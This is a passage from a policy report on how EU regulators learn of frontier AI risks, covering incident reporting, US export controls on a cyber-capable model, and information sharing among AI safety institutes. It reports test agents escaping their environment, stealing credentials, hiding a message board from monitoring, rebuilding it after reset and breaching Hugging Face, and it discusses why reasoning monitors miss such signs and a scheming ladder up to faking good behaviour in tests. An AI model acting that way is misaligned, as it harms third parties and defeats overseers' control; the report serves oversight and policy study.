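Another possibility is to treat some internal use as release. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that models may fall under the Act even if their makers never offer them to the public. The Commission told MLex that internal use, including the kind of testing OpenAI and Anthropic did, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. This approach would bring many more tests under the Act, but a company could not be sure in advance which ones.

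Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green lawmaker who helped negotiate the Act, said the Commission's answer did not provide enough legal certainty and that the law would need updating if the exemption turned out to cover such cases. He thinks the risk arises once the technology exists, which can be well before its release. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer on Ireland's AI Advisory Council, went further, saying the Act was not enough to regulate the most advanced models, partly because the AI Office could do little more than impose fines. That seems to understate the Office's powers. Cornelißen notes that Article 93 lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and Regnier mentioned these options publicly in September.

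Küsters proposes a smaller change. The Commission would clarify how companies should report serious incidents from tests before release, through the Code of Practice, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism. Küsters compares this with aviation, where independent investigators cover test flights as well as ordinary ones. Guidance would be quicker than new legislation, but if a court read the exemption broadly, guidance could not override it.

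The Commission may also be able to act without settling whether the companies had a duty to report. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. To enforce the duty to assess those risks, the Commission would still have to deal with the exemption, and legal experts had already questioned in October whether the Act covers internal research.

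Even if the Act covers a test, it requires reports only of serious incidents. Nobody has shown any theft or measurable harm on the German wiki, so it is hard to say which deadline, if any, applied. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly, since it clearly reported only the most serious of its known cases.

### What a complete report would have contained

The companies had already published much of what a full report on Hugging Face would have contained. The last column of the table is a judgement of what such a report could have added.

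| Detail | Already public | What a full report could have added |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws at Hugging Face | Two weaknesses in how it processed datasets | Little, once Hugging Face had repaired them |
| Flaw in software from another supplier, used in OpenAI's test environment | That the flaw existed and the supplier had not known of it | Technical details that could endanger the supplier's other customers until they had a fix |
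| Stolen passwords and access keys | That the agents had collected some | Which systems they opened |
| Gaps in OpenAI's monitoring | How the message board escaped notice and came back | Which warning signs OpenAI might still miss |
| Other organisations' systems | That the agents had reached four more platforms | Where these were and how the agents got in |

Hugging Face published the first of these itself. Fortune's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) contrasts Hugging Face's detailed account with OpenAI's much shorter one. The figure of four more platforms comes from the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), an AI-generated summary and therefore weaker evidence than the companies' own statements.

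The flaw in the other supplier's software was probably the most dangerous item in July. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* reports that the flaw was going through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the supplier privately and withholds the details while the supplier prepares a fix. Anyone who obtained those details early could have attacked other users of the same product. The AI Office could have judged whether OpenAI had contained its models properly without them, knowing only that such a flaw existed, that the supplier had been told, and when a fix was likely.

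Stolen passwords and keys are easier to deal with, because they become useless when their owner replaces them and a report never has to include them. But a list of the systems they opened could still show an attacker which targets were worth trying.

Gaps in monitoring last longer, because a company may need months to improve how it watches its models. Even so, two OpenAI staff members, Michael Dalton and Eric Wallace, discussed these gaps openly when they described the incident at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. According to Küsters, they said that the agents had turned a piece of internal software into a message board. OpenAI's monitoring missed this, and the company discovered it only about two months later, through an unrelated outage. OpenAI reset the board and closed the flaws that had made it possible, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. The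 agents went back to sharing ways of breaking out, and eventually reached Hugging Face.

Some agents had apparently written in their reasoning that what they were doing was illegitimate. Such passages were hard to find among millions of test runs, because an alarm that reacted to every suspicious phrase would go off too often to be useful. An attacker who knew this could try to make a harmful agent's behaviour look like the harmless behaviour that sets off false alarms. A regulator also needs to know this, or it may put too much trust in a company's assurance that it reads its models' reasoning.

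The first discovery of the message board was also a near miss. If OpenAI had reported it then, the AI Office would have had a warning before the break-in at Hugging Face. But the Act did not require separate reports on near misses.

### Why information was missing

The best-documented reason is that OpenAI did not notice the incidents in time. By its own account, it learned of the attack on Hugging Face when Hugging Face notified it, and outside researchers found the wiki. Stricter secrecy rules or a clearer legal duty to report would not have led the company to report something it had missed. However, Huxiu says that experts later found that OpenAI's team had seen unusual communication between agents as early as May and had let training continue, and Reuters found that the leadership knew about the wiki weeks before confirming it.

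In the RubyGems case, OpenAI describes harmless use of a public registry, while the researchers describe an attempted attack. If OpenAI believed its own account, it could reasonably have concluded that it had no serious incident to report, but this is an inference. OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly that it relied on the exemption for testing or on the definition of a serious incident.

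Only a little evidence suggests that secrecy played a part. Coordinated disclosure is a documented security reason for keeping the supplier's flaw out of public accounts, but OpenAI may still have given the details to the AI Office in confidence. Neither company appears to have said that it withheld anything from the Office because a leak would be dangerous or because American law forbade sharing it. OpenAI's talk at Black Hat covered weaknesses that the company could not fix quickly, which is evidence against a general policy of silence on security grounds.

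The Commission's questions in November support the same conclusion. A company can say how many incidents it had, which of them affected the EU and what it has changed since, without explaining how to repeat an attack. The questions suggest that the voluntary documents lacked this information. If so, fear of leaks is a poor explanation for most of the omissions. The names of affected organisations are a partial exception, because victims may have asked for confidentiality.

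Companies may also say little because they fear the consequences of reporting. LawAI, a legal research institute, defends mandatory reporting by arguing that companies may otherwise be reluctant to disclose serious events. The Commission has tried to reduce that reluctance by stating in its template that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal notes. But a candid report can still prompt an investigation, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now face that prospect. On 25 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, urged OpenAI to release the details of the hack so that others in the industry could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*.

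The replies to the AI Office's requests may be more sensitive than the original incident reports. A report on Hugging Face mostly describes flaws that have since been fixed, whereas an answer about how a company contains its models, or why it finds new ones harder to monitor, describes defences still in use. The Commission told MLex that it was working on the incidents with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, so some of the material may be shared beyond the AI Office.

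A foreign government could have helped the AI Office in some of these cases by sharing what it knew. The law enforcement agency that received Hugging Face's complaint had evidence of an attack by an unidentified AI agent before OpenAI identified its own models as responsible. If that agency was outside the EU and had passed on a short warning, the AI Office could have asked the leading developers, several days before OpenAI's announcement, whether their agents were responsible. The warning would have needed only the date, the target and the fact that an AI agent had carried out the attack, not the flaws or the stolen keys.

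## US limits on foreign access to Mythos 5 and to cryptography findings

In June 2026, the US government stopped foreigners from using two new Anthropic models, days after the company had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos technology. In December, news broke that an American intelligence agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some of their research on encryption. In both cases, the US government had a say in what Europeans could learn about a danger that also affects them.

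### From Anthropic's offer to ENISA's access

Anthropic first presented Mythos in April 2026. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that an early version, Mythos Preview, found thousands of software vulnerabilities, and that the company limited it to about 200 organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing. After meeting the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May, Anthropic offered ENISA a place in the programme. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would be the first EU agency with access.

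ENISA could not start work immediately. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* says that the EU first had to set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards, and that an ENISA official confirmed the agency had no active access. A source told Agence Europe that the two sides still had to agree on terms.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general release, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

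Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

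ENISA probably lost access it had been promised rather than access it already had, though accounts differ. It had no active access in early June, and no report suggests that it gained any before 12 June. Constantin wrote that the agency "was cut off", and the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says that the EU had already negotiated an agreement on access.

Some early users, including the security company Dragos and the network supplier Cisco, kept access to Mythos Preview, probably because the order named only the two new models. On 26 June, Commerce lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, according to the letter quoted by Tech Policy Press. Anthropic called the organisations "cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" (Fortune, 2026) and said they were American. If the list included only US organisations,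 a French engineer at an approved American company could use Mythos 5, but ENISA could not.

In the Commission's first response, spokesperson Thomas Regnier acknowledged that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns but said that measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Star's *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says* (2026). The Decoder reported that he also called the problem a "shared challenge".

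Commerce withdrew the restrictions on 30 June, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still coordinating their access with the US government. On 10 September, Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The agency already had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, Techzine reported.

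About 100 days passed between the offer and the confirmed access. The export order was in force for only 18 of them, and 72 came after Commerce withdrew it. Neither side has publicly explained the delay after the withdrawal, which could reflect the talks with Washington, the negotiations over security terms, or both. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the agreement followed a parliamentary intervention, but the Commission has not said whether pressure led to it.

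### The legal power and the reason given

Ten days before the June order, President Trump set up a voluntary system for vetting advanced models before release, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The June order was compulsory. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls it the first known time the US has used export controls on a particular frontier model.

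The order was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a Commerce regulation that allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers it unprecedented to use these grounds against all foreign persons, regardless of country.

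Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026) reports that an official told Axios that another company claimed to have bypassed the model's safeguards, and that Anthropic had earlier declined a request to pause the release. Anthropic later identified the other company as Amazon. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

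Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. Every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including its own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, though the company had an obvious interest in this result. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the American government's AI testing body, tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The US government does not appear to have published evidence that the bypass gave access to anything more dangerous. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require such a review.

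Lawyers disagree about whether the order was valid. Lawfare found the legal framework at least "facially plausible". *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless, sets out the government's argument that if a bypass might give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the technical details later.

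The main objection is that using a model over the internet may not be an export. Mayer Brown points to three Commerce opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of software as outside the export rules as long as the user received no source code or technology. Congress is considering a bill that would extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that at least some lawmakers think Commerce lacks that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the court may never have to decide the question.

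A single report of a bypass that the model's maker considered minor led to the order and a worldwide shutdown. The researchers may have been right to report it, but other companies may now hesitate to share similar findings with a government.

### Using a model and reading about it

A person with access to Mythos 5 can use it to examine new software and ask it new questions, whereas a report contains only the results its author chose to include. ENISA would therefore need access to the model to look for flaws in a system used only in Europe, but the AI Office could learn from a report that the model had broken into a test network.

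Giving a regulator access to a model also carries different risks from sending it a report. An intruder who took over ENISA's account could use the model to attack others. Anthropic could close the account within minutes, but it could not recall a leaked report. A foreign government can cut off a regulator's access to a model overnight, as the June order showed, but the regulator can keep using a report it already holds.

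American export rules depend on what counts as "technology" and what counts as its "release". Technology roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that ordinary use of Fable 5 probably releases no technology, because the user never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

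Commerce could reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers (distillation). Harvard Law Review counters that engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States that program as a deemed export.

There is less doubt that sending a report counts as a release, because the sender hands over the information in it. The main question is whether that information counts as controlled technology. The middle column below is a judgement based on these definitions, and no court has ruled on it.

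| What the foreign body receives | Would US export rules cover it? | Can the sender take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Probably | No |
| Use of the model over the internet | Disputed | Yes |
| A report with test scores only | Probably not | No |
| A report with working exploit code or methods for bringing out a dangerous ability | Possibly, depending on what the code or method helps someone build or use | No |
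| Material already available to the public | Generally not | No |

The June letter restricted the models but not reports about them, so it did not by itself stop Anthropic from informing the AI Office. However, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested, according to Harvard Law Review, that a model's individual answers might count as technology if they contain information necessary to develop a controlled item. If Commerce adopted that theory, a company might need an American licence to include the most revealing sample answers in its Model Reports to the AI Office.

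This would also affect governments that relay reports, because the June licence requirement covered "reexports", meaning transfers from one foreign country to another. If an American company gave the British institute a report containing controlled technology, the institute might need the US government's permission before passing it to the AI Office. This would work like originator control, except that the US government rather than the company would give consent. A sender can reduce the risk by separating the findings from the exploit code and methods, so that recipients can at least pass on the findings freely.

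### The cryptography findings

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. The agency wanted further work limited to a small team coordinating with it, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The request concerned research findings rather than access to a model.

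Anthropic and OpenAI had told the US government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. On 5 December they published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

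No public account appears to mention an EU body among those the companies told. The companies or the US government may have informed European agencies in confidence. If not, European banks and governments may be relying on encryption with weaknesses known to two American companies and the NSA. The NSA spies on foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, so a European government could reasonably worry that the agency might want to use a weakness before anyone fixes it. There is no public evidence that it has done so here.

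The AI Act may not fill this gap. A weakness that nobody has exploited has caused no harm, so it is not a serious incident. The companies might still have to describe the underlying ability in their Model Reports, since a model that can find new attacks on encryption poses an obvious cyber risk. A formal secrecy order or an export restriction might justify a redaction under the Code of Practice, but a request from the NSA would not on its own, because it is not a law.

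Waiting for a fix is also harder here than with an ordinary software flaw. A company can often patch one program in weeks, but replacing a widely used encryption method can take years because thousands of products have to change together. An early warning would let European agencies begin that work. But even a warning without technical details could reveal which method to attack, so it would have to go to only a few recipients.

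In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. A pause at two companies would not stop researchers elsewhere from finding the same weaknesses, and it could delay work on replacements. This argument supports the companies' decision to continue. It also suggests that the restriction on the findings should be temporary, and that the companies should meanwhile warn the people who can replace the affected methods, including those outside the United States.

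### The case for limits and the case for access

The US government has good reason to be careful about who can use Mythos 5. Anthropic says the model finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Each additional user adds an account that an attacker could steal. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (Calcara and Meyers, 2026) is generally critical of how little Washington consults its allies, but it accepts that wider access can help other countries exploit a technology in ways that endanger the West.

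This supports vetting users more than it supports excluding foreigners. The Amazon technique would have worked just as well for an American criminal, while ENISA had a defensive purpose and was already negotiating security terms. The order protected against American misuse only because Anthropic shut the models down for everyone. A rule based on the user's purpose and security would have addressed the risk more directly, although checking these takes longer than issuing an order.

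Restrictions also become less useful as other models catch up. The British institute found that downloadable models trail closed ones by four to seven months. If that gap also applies to Mythos 5, attackers could have a comparable model between October 2026 and January 2027. ENISA got access in September, so it would have had a head start of only one to four months. A stronger model may take longer to match, but delays like ENISA's can use up much of the time that restrictions are meant to give defenders.

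The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), sent to the Council in July, accepts that safety may justify limits on access to these capabilities. But it objects that access often depends on "non-transparent, foreign-led processes", which may keep European authorities and operators of critical infrastructure from using the capabilities in time. It also warns that Europe could remain dependent on systems "that others can suddenly switch off".

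The June order is strong evidence for that concern but weaker evidence that Europeans must use a model themselves to be protected from it. If an American partner finds a flaw in software that European hospitals also use, the hospitals benefit from the patch without access to Mythos. They need direct access, or someone willing to test for them, mainly for software that the American partners do not examine. A regulator also needs access to check whether a company's report is accurate.

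The EU was also partly unprepared, as in early June it still had to set up a secure way for ENISA to use the model. The Commission now plans to produce a "Blueprint" for structured access by the end of 2026, with criteria for who should get access and measures for when a company or foreign authority withdraws it. ENISA and the Commission's research centre are to build a secure testing platform by then, and an EU capacity for evaluating models is due in 2027. These plans could address some American security concerns, but the Blueprint will place no new obligations on companies and cannot override a US export order.

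If Commerce repeated its June order today, the AI Office could demand access to a model for testing while US law barred the company from granting that access without a licence. The two governments could avoid this by agreeing in advance on a licence exception for named regulators and cybersecurity agencies. The letter of 26 June shows that Commerce can write such an exception quickly. In April, two months before the order, Calcara and Meyers had recommended regular talks and joint planning to avoid surprises. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government quickly of significant bypasses and to share its threat reports before publication. The announcement included no matching promise to the EU, so the AI Office may continue to hear later than the US government about dangers that do not yet count as serious incidents.

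## Exchange of evaluation results among AI safety institutes

The AI Office already works with foreign evaluators through a network of ten government bodies that develop and run tests of advanced AI. Members mostly share testing methods. Their published joint tests have avoided findings that would do serious damage if leaked, so the network has not yet shown that it can handle such findings safely.

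### What the network shares

The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU (through the AI Office), France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States.

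As Thurnherr notes, members promised at their first meeting to share research findings and domestic evaluation results "as appropriate", which left each institute to decide what was appropriate. In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* still listed what to share and what not to share as an open question for members.

The network had published results from three joint testing exercises by November 2026. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes the third, a 2025 test of AI agents. All ten members except the United States took part, although one set of tasks ran on software from the US institute. The participants wanted to learn how to test agents rather than to rate particular models, and their report identifies the models only by letters.

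Singapore led tests of fraud and of leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages. Britain led the cybersecurity tests, in which the British institute, the Australian institute and the AI Office gave two open models 119 hacking exercises from two public collections. They allowed ten attempts at each task and changed one setting at a time. The choice of collection affected the success rate more than anything else they varied. One model used up its allowance of text in about 81% of its failed attempts on the harder collection, but doubling the allowance barely helped. In the fraud and leakage tests, AI models acting as judges disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge, according to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*

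Findings like these can help the AI Office read a foreign test report critically. For example, its staff would know to ask whether people had checked an automated judge's verdicts. The Office also gained practice in running tests. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the Office was one of only three members to run the hacking tests. Adan and colleagues found no record of the Office designing any part of the three exercises. It can therefore run a test that someone else has designed, as it would need to do to check a foreign finding, but the sender would have to supply the test.

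Unlike this exercise, a sensitive evaluation might involve an unreleased model and secret tasks, and its records would show which prompts got round the safeguards. Pairs of institutes have exchanged results closer to this kind. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, report that the British institute gave its American counterpart the results of its tests on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, under an agreement between the two countries. No similar transfer to the AI Office appears to be public.

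In July 2026 the Canadian institute, part of the government department ISED, proposed what evaluators should share and with whom. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends openness by default but distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the model's developer. Evaluators would keep jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards) from the public, but could send them securely to the developer or to members of the network, including the AI Office. The proposal does not specify how secure the transfer must be, or whether a recipient may use the material to enforce the law.

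### Thurnherr's three tiers

Thurnherr's 2025 framework was an earlier attempt to sort this information, written for the British and American institutes. An institute first asks whether sharing an item would build trust, capacity or consensus, or bring some other benefit. If so, it asks two questions about the risk:

- Is the item sensitive or proprietary?
- If it leaked, could it advance research into AI capabilities or increase national security risks, for example through misuse?

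If both answers are no, the institute shares the item with the whole network. If either is clearly yes, the institute withholds the item from the network for now but might still give it to a trusted ally. Uncertain cases need a separate decision.

| Tier | What Thurnherr puts in it |
|---|---|
| "No Brainers": share by default | Incident definitions, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, lessons about running an institute |
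| "Gray Area": decide case by case | Evaluation results shared after a model's release, detailed test methods, preliminary research, risk estimates and forecasts |
| "High Trust": keep out of the network | Evaluation results shared before release, detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, access to unreleased models, model weights and other trade secrets |

A result from a pre-release test moves from the third tier to the second when the model is released. The change makes commercial sense because rivals can then study the model themselves. It is harder to justify on security grounds, since a result showing how the model helps an attacker may become more dangerous once anyone can use the model.

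The framework works better on parts of a report than on whole reports. In the Hugging Face case, a government could have shared a short warning with the whole network, but details of the unpatched flaw in another supplier's software would have belonged in the third tier. Thurnherr accepts that less detailed reports of cyber incidents might be shareable and recommends splitting all the categories into narrower ones.

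Thurnherr's two risk questions concern the information rather than the recipient. A British official deciding whether to send something to the AI Office would also have to ask whether the office has secure computers, whether it must answer public requests for documents, and whether it can fine the company that supplied the data.

### Why test methods can be as dangerous as results

A test result describes what one model did under certain conditions. An attacker who obtained the evaluators' techniques, such as better instructions or extra tools, could also try them on other models, including downloadable ones that their makers can no longer withdraw or monitor.

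The test questions can be a hazard too. The Canadian institute observes that tests on biological or chemical weapons may need detailed questions and answers about how to make these weapons. Someone who stole the answers could use them without any AI model. The institute suggests telling outsiders how the evaluators built and checked the questions and answers, perhaps with harmless examples, instead of handing them over.

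Evaluators also keep questions secret to protect the test. If developers train a model on the questions, even by accident, its score no longer shows how well it would answer new ones. The AI Office would therefore have a reason to keep a British test secret long after developers had fixed the flaws it revealed.

General advice is much safer to publish than a working attack. The network completed its first guide to good practice in 2026, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the guide covers how to improve a model's performance during a test. Material that falls between such advice and a working attack is harder to judge. For biology, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes wider sharing only when there is high confidence that it will not create an information hazard.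 This is more cautious than Canada's general presumption of openness, and seems right for a field where one leaked method could do lasting harm.

### Reporting early signs of danger

Pistillo and Stix, of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, want companies to report a dangerous capability before it has fully developed. They argue that existing rules and voluntary commitments often provide the information too late for anyone to prepare. Their proposal breaks a dangerous capability down into "precursory capabilities", the simpler skills it requires. They compare these to the lock-picking skills a burglar needs before he can empty a vault.

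Pistillo and Stix illustrate this with scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its makers did not intend. They arrange the skills involved in zones leading up to a "red line", a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. At the early end, a model can reason about itself and the existence of oversight. Later it can reason that people would stop it if they discovered its goals. Closer to the red line, it can hide its abilities or fake good behaviour in tests, and eventually it can do so under strong oversight.

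The proposal has four steps:

1. A company reports an early sign as soon as its own tests find one, before releasing the model.
2. The report goes to an AI safety institute.
3. The institute protects the information more strictly as the capability approaches the red line, classifying it as a state secret if necessary.
4. The institute alerts its foreign counterparts, provided they can protect the information adequately.

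An early alert can be as short as "A model has reached the third zone for hacking." Other institutes could then prepare without being told how the model did it. But the institutes would first have to agree on the zones, and Pistillo and Stix offer their list for scheming only as an example. They hoped to have a reporting framework in place by February 2025, but no institute appears to have announced one based on these zones.

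Early signs may also cause many false alarms, because a skill can be necessary for a dangerous act without making that act likely. Conversely, a model may pass through several zones between two tests, especially if its developer tests only major new versions. The first alert could then arrive when the danger is already close.

More people need to prepare for a capability as it becomes more dangerous, but stricter classification reduces the number who may read about it. An AI Office official without security clearance could lose access to the reports just as they became urgent. Pistillo and Stix suggest sharing a less sensitive version that contains only what the recipient needs in order to act. This works only if someone writes that version before an official in Brussels asks for it.

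### A member that can fine companies

Pistillo and Stix chose institutes as recipients partly because most of them are not regulators, so companies can speak to them with less fear of legal consequences. The AI Office is an exception. Its staff test models alongside foreign colleagues, but it can also investigate and fine the companies that made those models.

Suppose a company lets the British institute test an unreleased model, and the institute finds that the model can break into company networks unaided. The institute tells the AI Office, which demands the company's risk assessment, finds it inadequate and imposes a fine. The company may then refuse the next British test, and the institute would lose its source of information because it shared the finding. The AI Office could still use its powers to demand documents and access, but without the institute's findings it might not know what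 to ask for.

Pistillo and Stix suggest several ways around this, including an internal firewall between the AI Office's safety testers and its enforcement staff. They cite the rules of ESMA, the EU's financial markets authority, whose staff may disclose confidential information only in summaries that do not identify individual firms. The precedent is imperfect because such a rule mainly limits what staff tell outsiders, while a firewall in the AI Office would also have to limit what colleagues tell each other.

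Anonymous summaries would offer little protection because the field has so few leading companies. If only three companies could have built a model, enforcement staff could send a formal request to all three. The firewall would also need an exception for serious danger, since a regulator could not reasonably ignore a warning that a model is about to cause a disaster. Companies would then doubt the firewall in the cases that worry them most. The firewall could still work well for test methods, which enforcement staff often don't need.

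**Safe harbours** protect people from liability for disclosing information. EU money-laundering law, for example, protects banks and their staff when they report suspicions in good faith. Banks usually report their customers, but an AI company would be reporting its own model, so it would also need protection from penalties for what the report reveals. An EU safe harbour would not release the British institute from a confidentiality promise made under British law.

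Leniency reduces or cancels a fine. Under EU cartel rules, the first company to provide enough evidence for an investigation pays no fine. This works largely because each cartel member fears that another will confess first. A company with a dangerous test result may have no such rival, but it might fear that an institute, an employee or a victim will report it. If institutes relay results to the AI Office, companies could therefore have a reason to report the results themselves, but also a reason to avoid outside tests.

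A closer precedent is the US Environmental Protection Agency's policy for companies that report their own violations, which waives the part of a penalty based on the seriousness of the offence. The AI Office could similarly reduce fines for companies that report test results promptly and completely. It could still restrict a dangerous model, as it should, but a company might fear a restriction more than a fine. None of the three remedies would prevent a leak.

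Leniency is probably the best of the three for reports directly from companies. A written promise to use results only as leads, not as evidence, may help more when an institute relays them, although the company would still face an investigation.

### Which tasks to share with the AI Office

The Oxford brief on the AI Office and the British institute proposes different levels of cooperation for different tasks. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend joint work where information is not very sensitive and neither side can solve a problem alone. The two can coordinate where avoiding duplication is enough, and keep each other informed elsewhere. They should work separately when a task involves secrets, when cooperation would take more effort than it is worth, or when their priorities differ. The table lists some of the brief's suggestions.

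| Task | What the two could share | What to keep separate |
|---|---|---|
| Developing and running evaluations | Tools, and joint tests of released models | Tests that need highly sensitive information or access |
| Interpreting results | Regular meetings, and recognition of each other's results | A second interpretation when the method is uncertain |
| Monitoring risks | Results of domestic monitoring | Sensitive risks and companies' secrets |
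| Setting risk thresholds | Ways of measuring risk | Thresholds that reflect domestic priorities |

The brief also suggests dividing the work. The British institute could concentrate on new testing methods and the most advanced capabilities, while the AI Office works on standard methods and their use in regulation. The authors think Britain's tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks could be particularly useful to the AI Office. These are also among the hardest tests to share safely, so the Office might benefit more from a British result with a clear account of its uncertainty than from the test itself.

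The distinction between released and unreleased models is a sensible starting point, but it leaves out much of what the AI Office needs. The main model in the Hugging Face attack, for example, was unreleased. Under the brief's proposals, the two bodies would probably have handled the most sensitive information about the attack separately. This would have reduced the risk of a leak but left the AI Office dependent on what OpenAI chose to tell it.

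### What has changed, and what remains untested

Within four months of the Oxford brief, the AI Office had run its hacking tests alongside Britain and Australia. The office can now also impose fines, which gives companies a more immediate reason to worry about what a safety institute tells it.

The American institute has changed more. Pistillo and Stix described institutes as neutral scientific bodies. In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary told the American one, by then called CAISI, to develop security guidelines and help industry write voluntary standards. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part in the network to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will continue to advocate for US interests.

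In June 2026 a congressional committee advanced a bill to give the institute a permanent legal basis, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). By November the institute had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' version of the same Associated Press story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the institute had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not released the voluntary framework for testing advanced models that it completed in August.

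These changes make it harder for the AI Office to predict what it will receive, and for other members to know who in Washington might read what they send. They do not prove that the American institute would mishandle a secret. If the institute publishes less, private exchange becomes more valuable to the Office but also more dependent on White House decisions.

Much of what these proposals assume has not been tested, at least in public. No one appears to have tried a firewall inside the AI Office, or measured whether companies give an institute less access when it shares results with a regulator. The joint exercises tested whether institutes could run comparable evaluations, but not whether they could keep a dangerous finding secret. To test this without a real finding, the British institute could send the AI Office an invented report with realistic markings and limits on its use. The two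 could then check who opened it, where copies went and how quickly the right people received the warning.

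## Incident reports collected by governments outside the EU

A government outside the EU can pass on only the incidents it knows about. Most leading AI developers are in the United States, but Congress does not appear to have passed a general duty to report AI incidents, so the main US reporting duties come from state laws. California's law covers few incidents and requires little detail. Its reports would be fairly safe to pass on, but the AI Office would mostly learn from them whom to question.

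### What California collects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident", which means one of four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury
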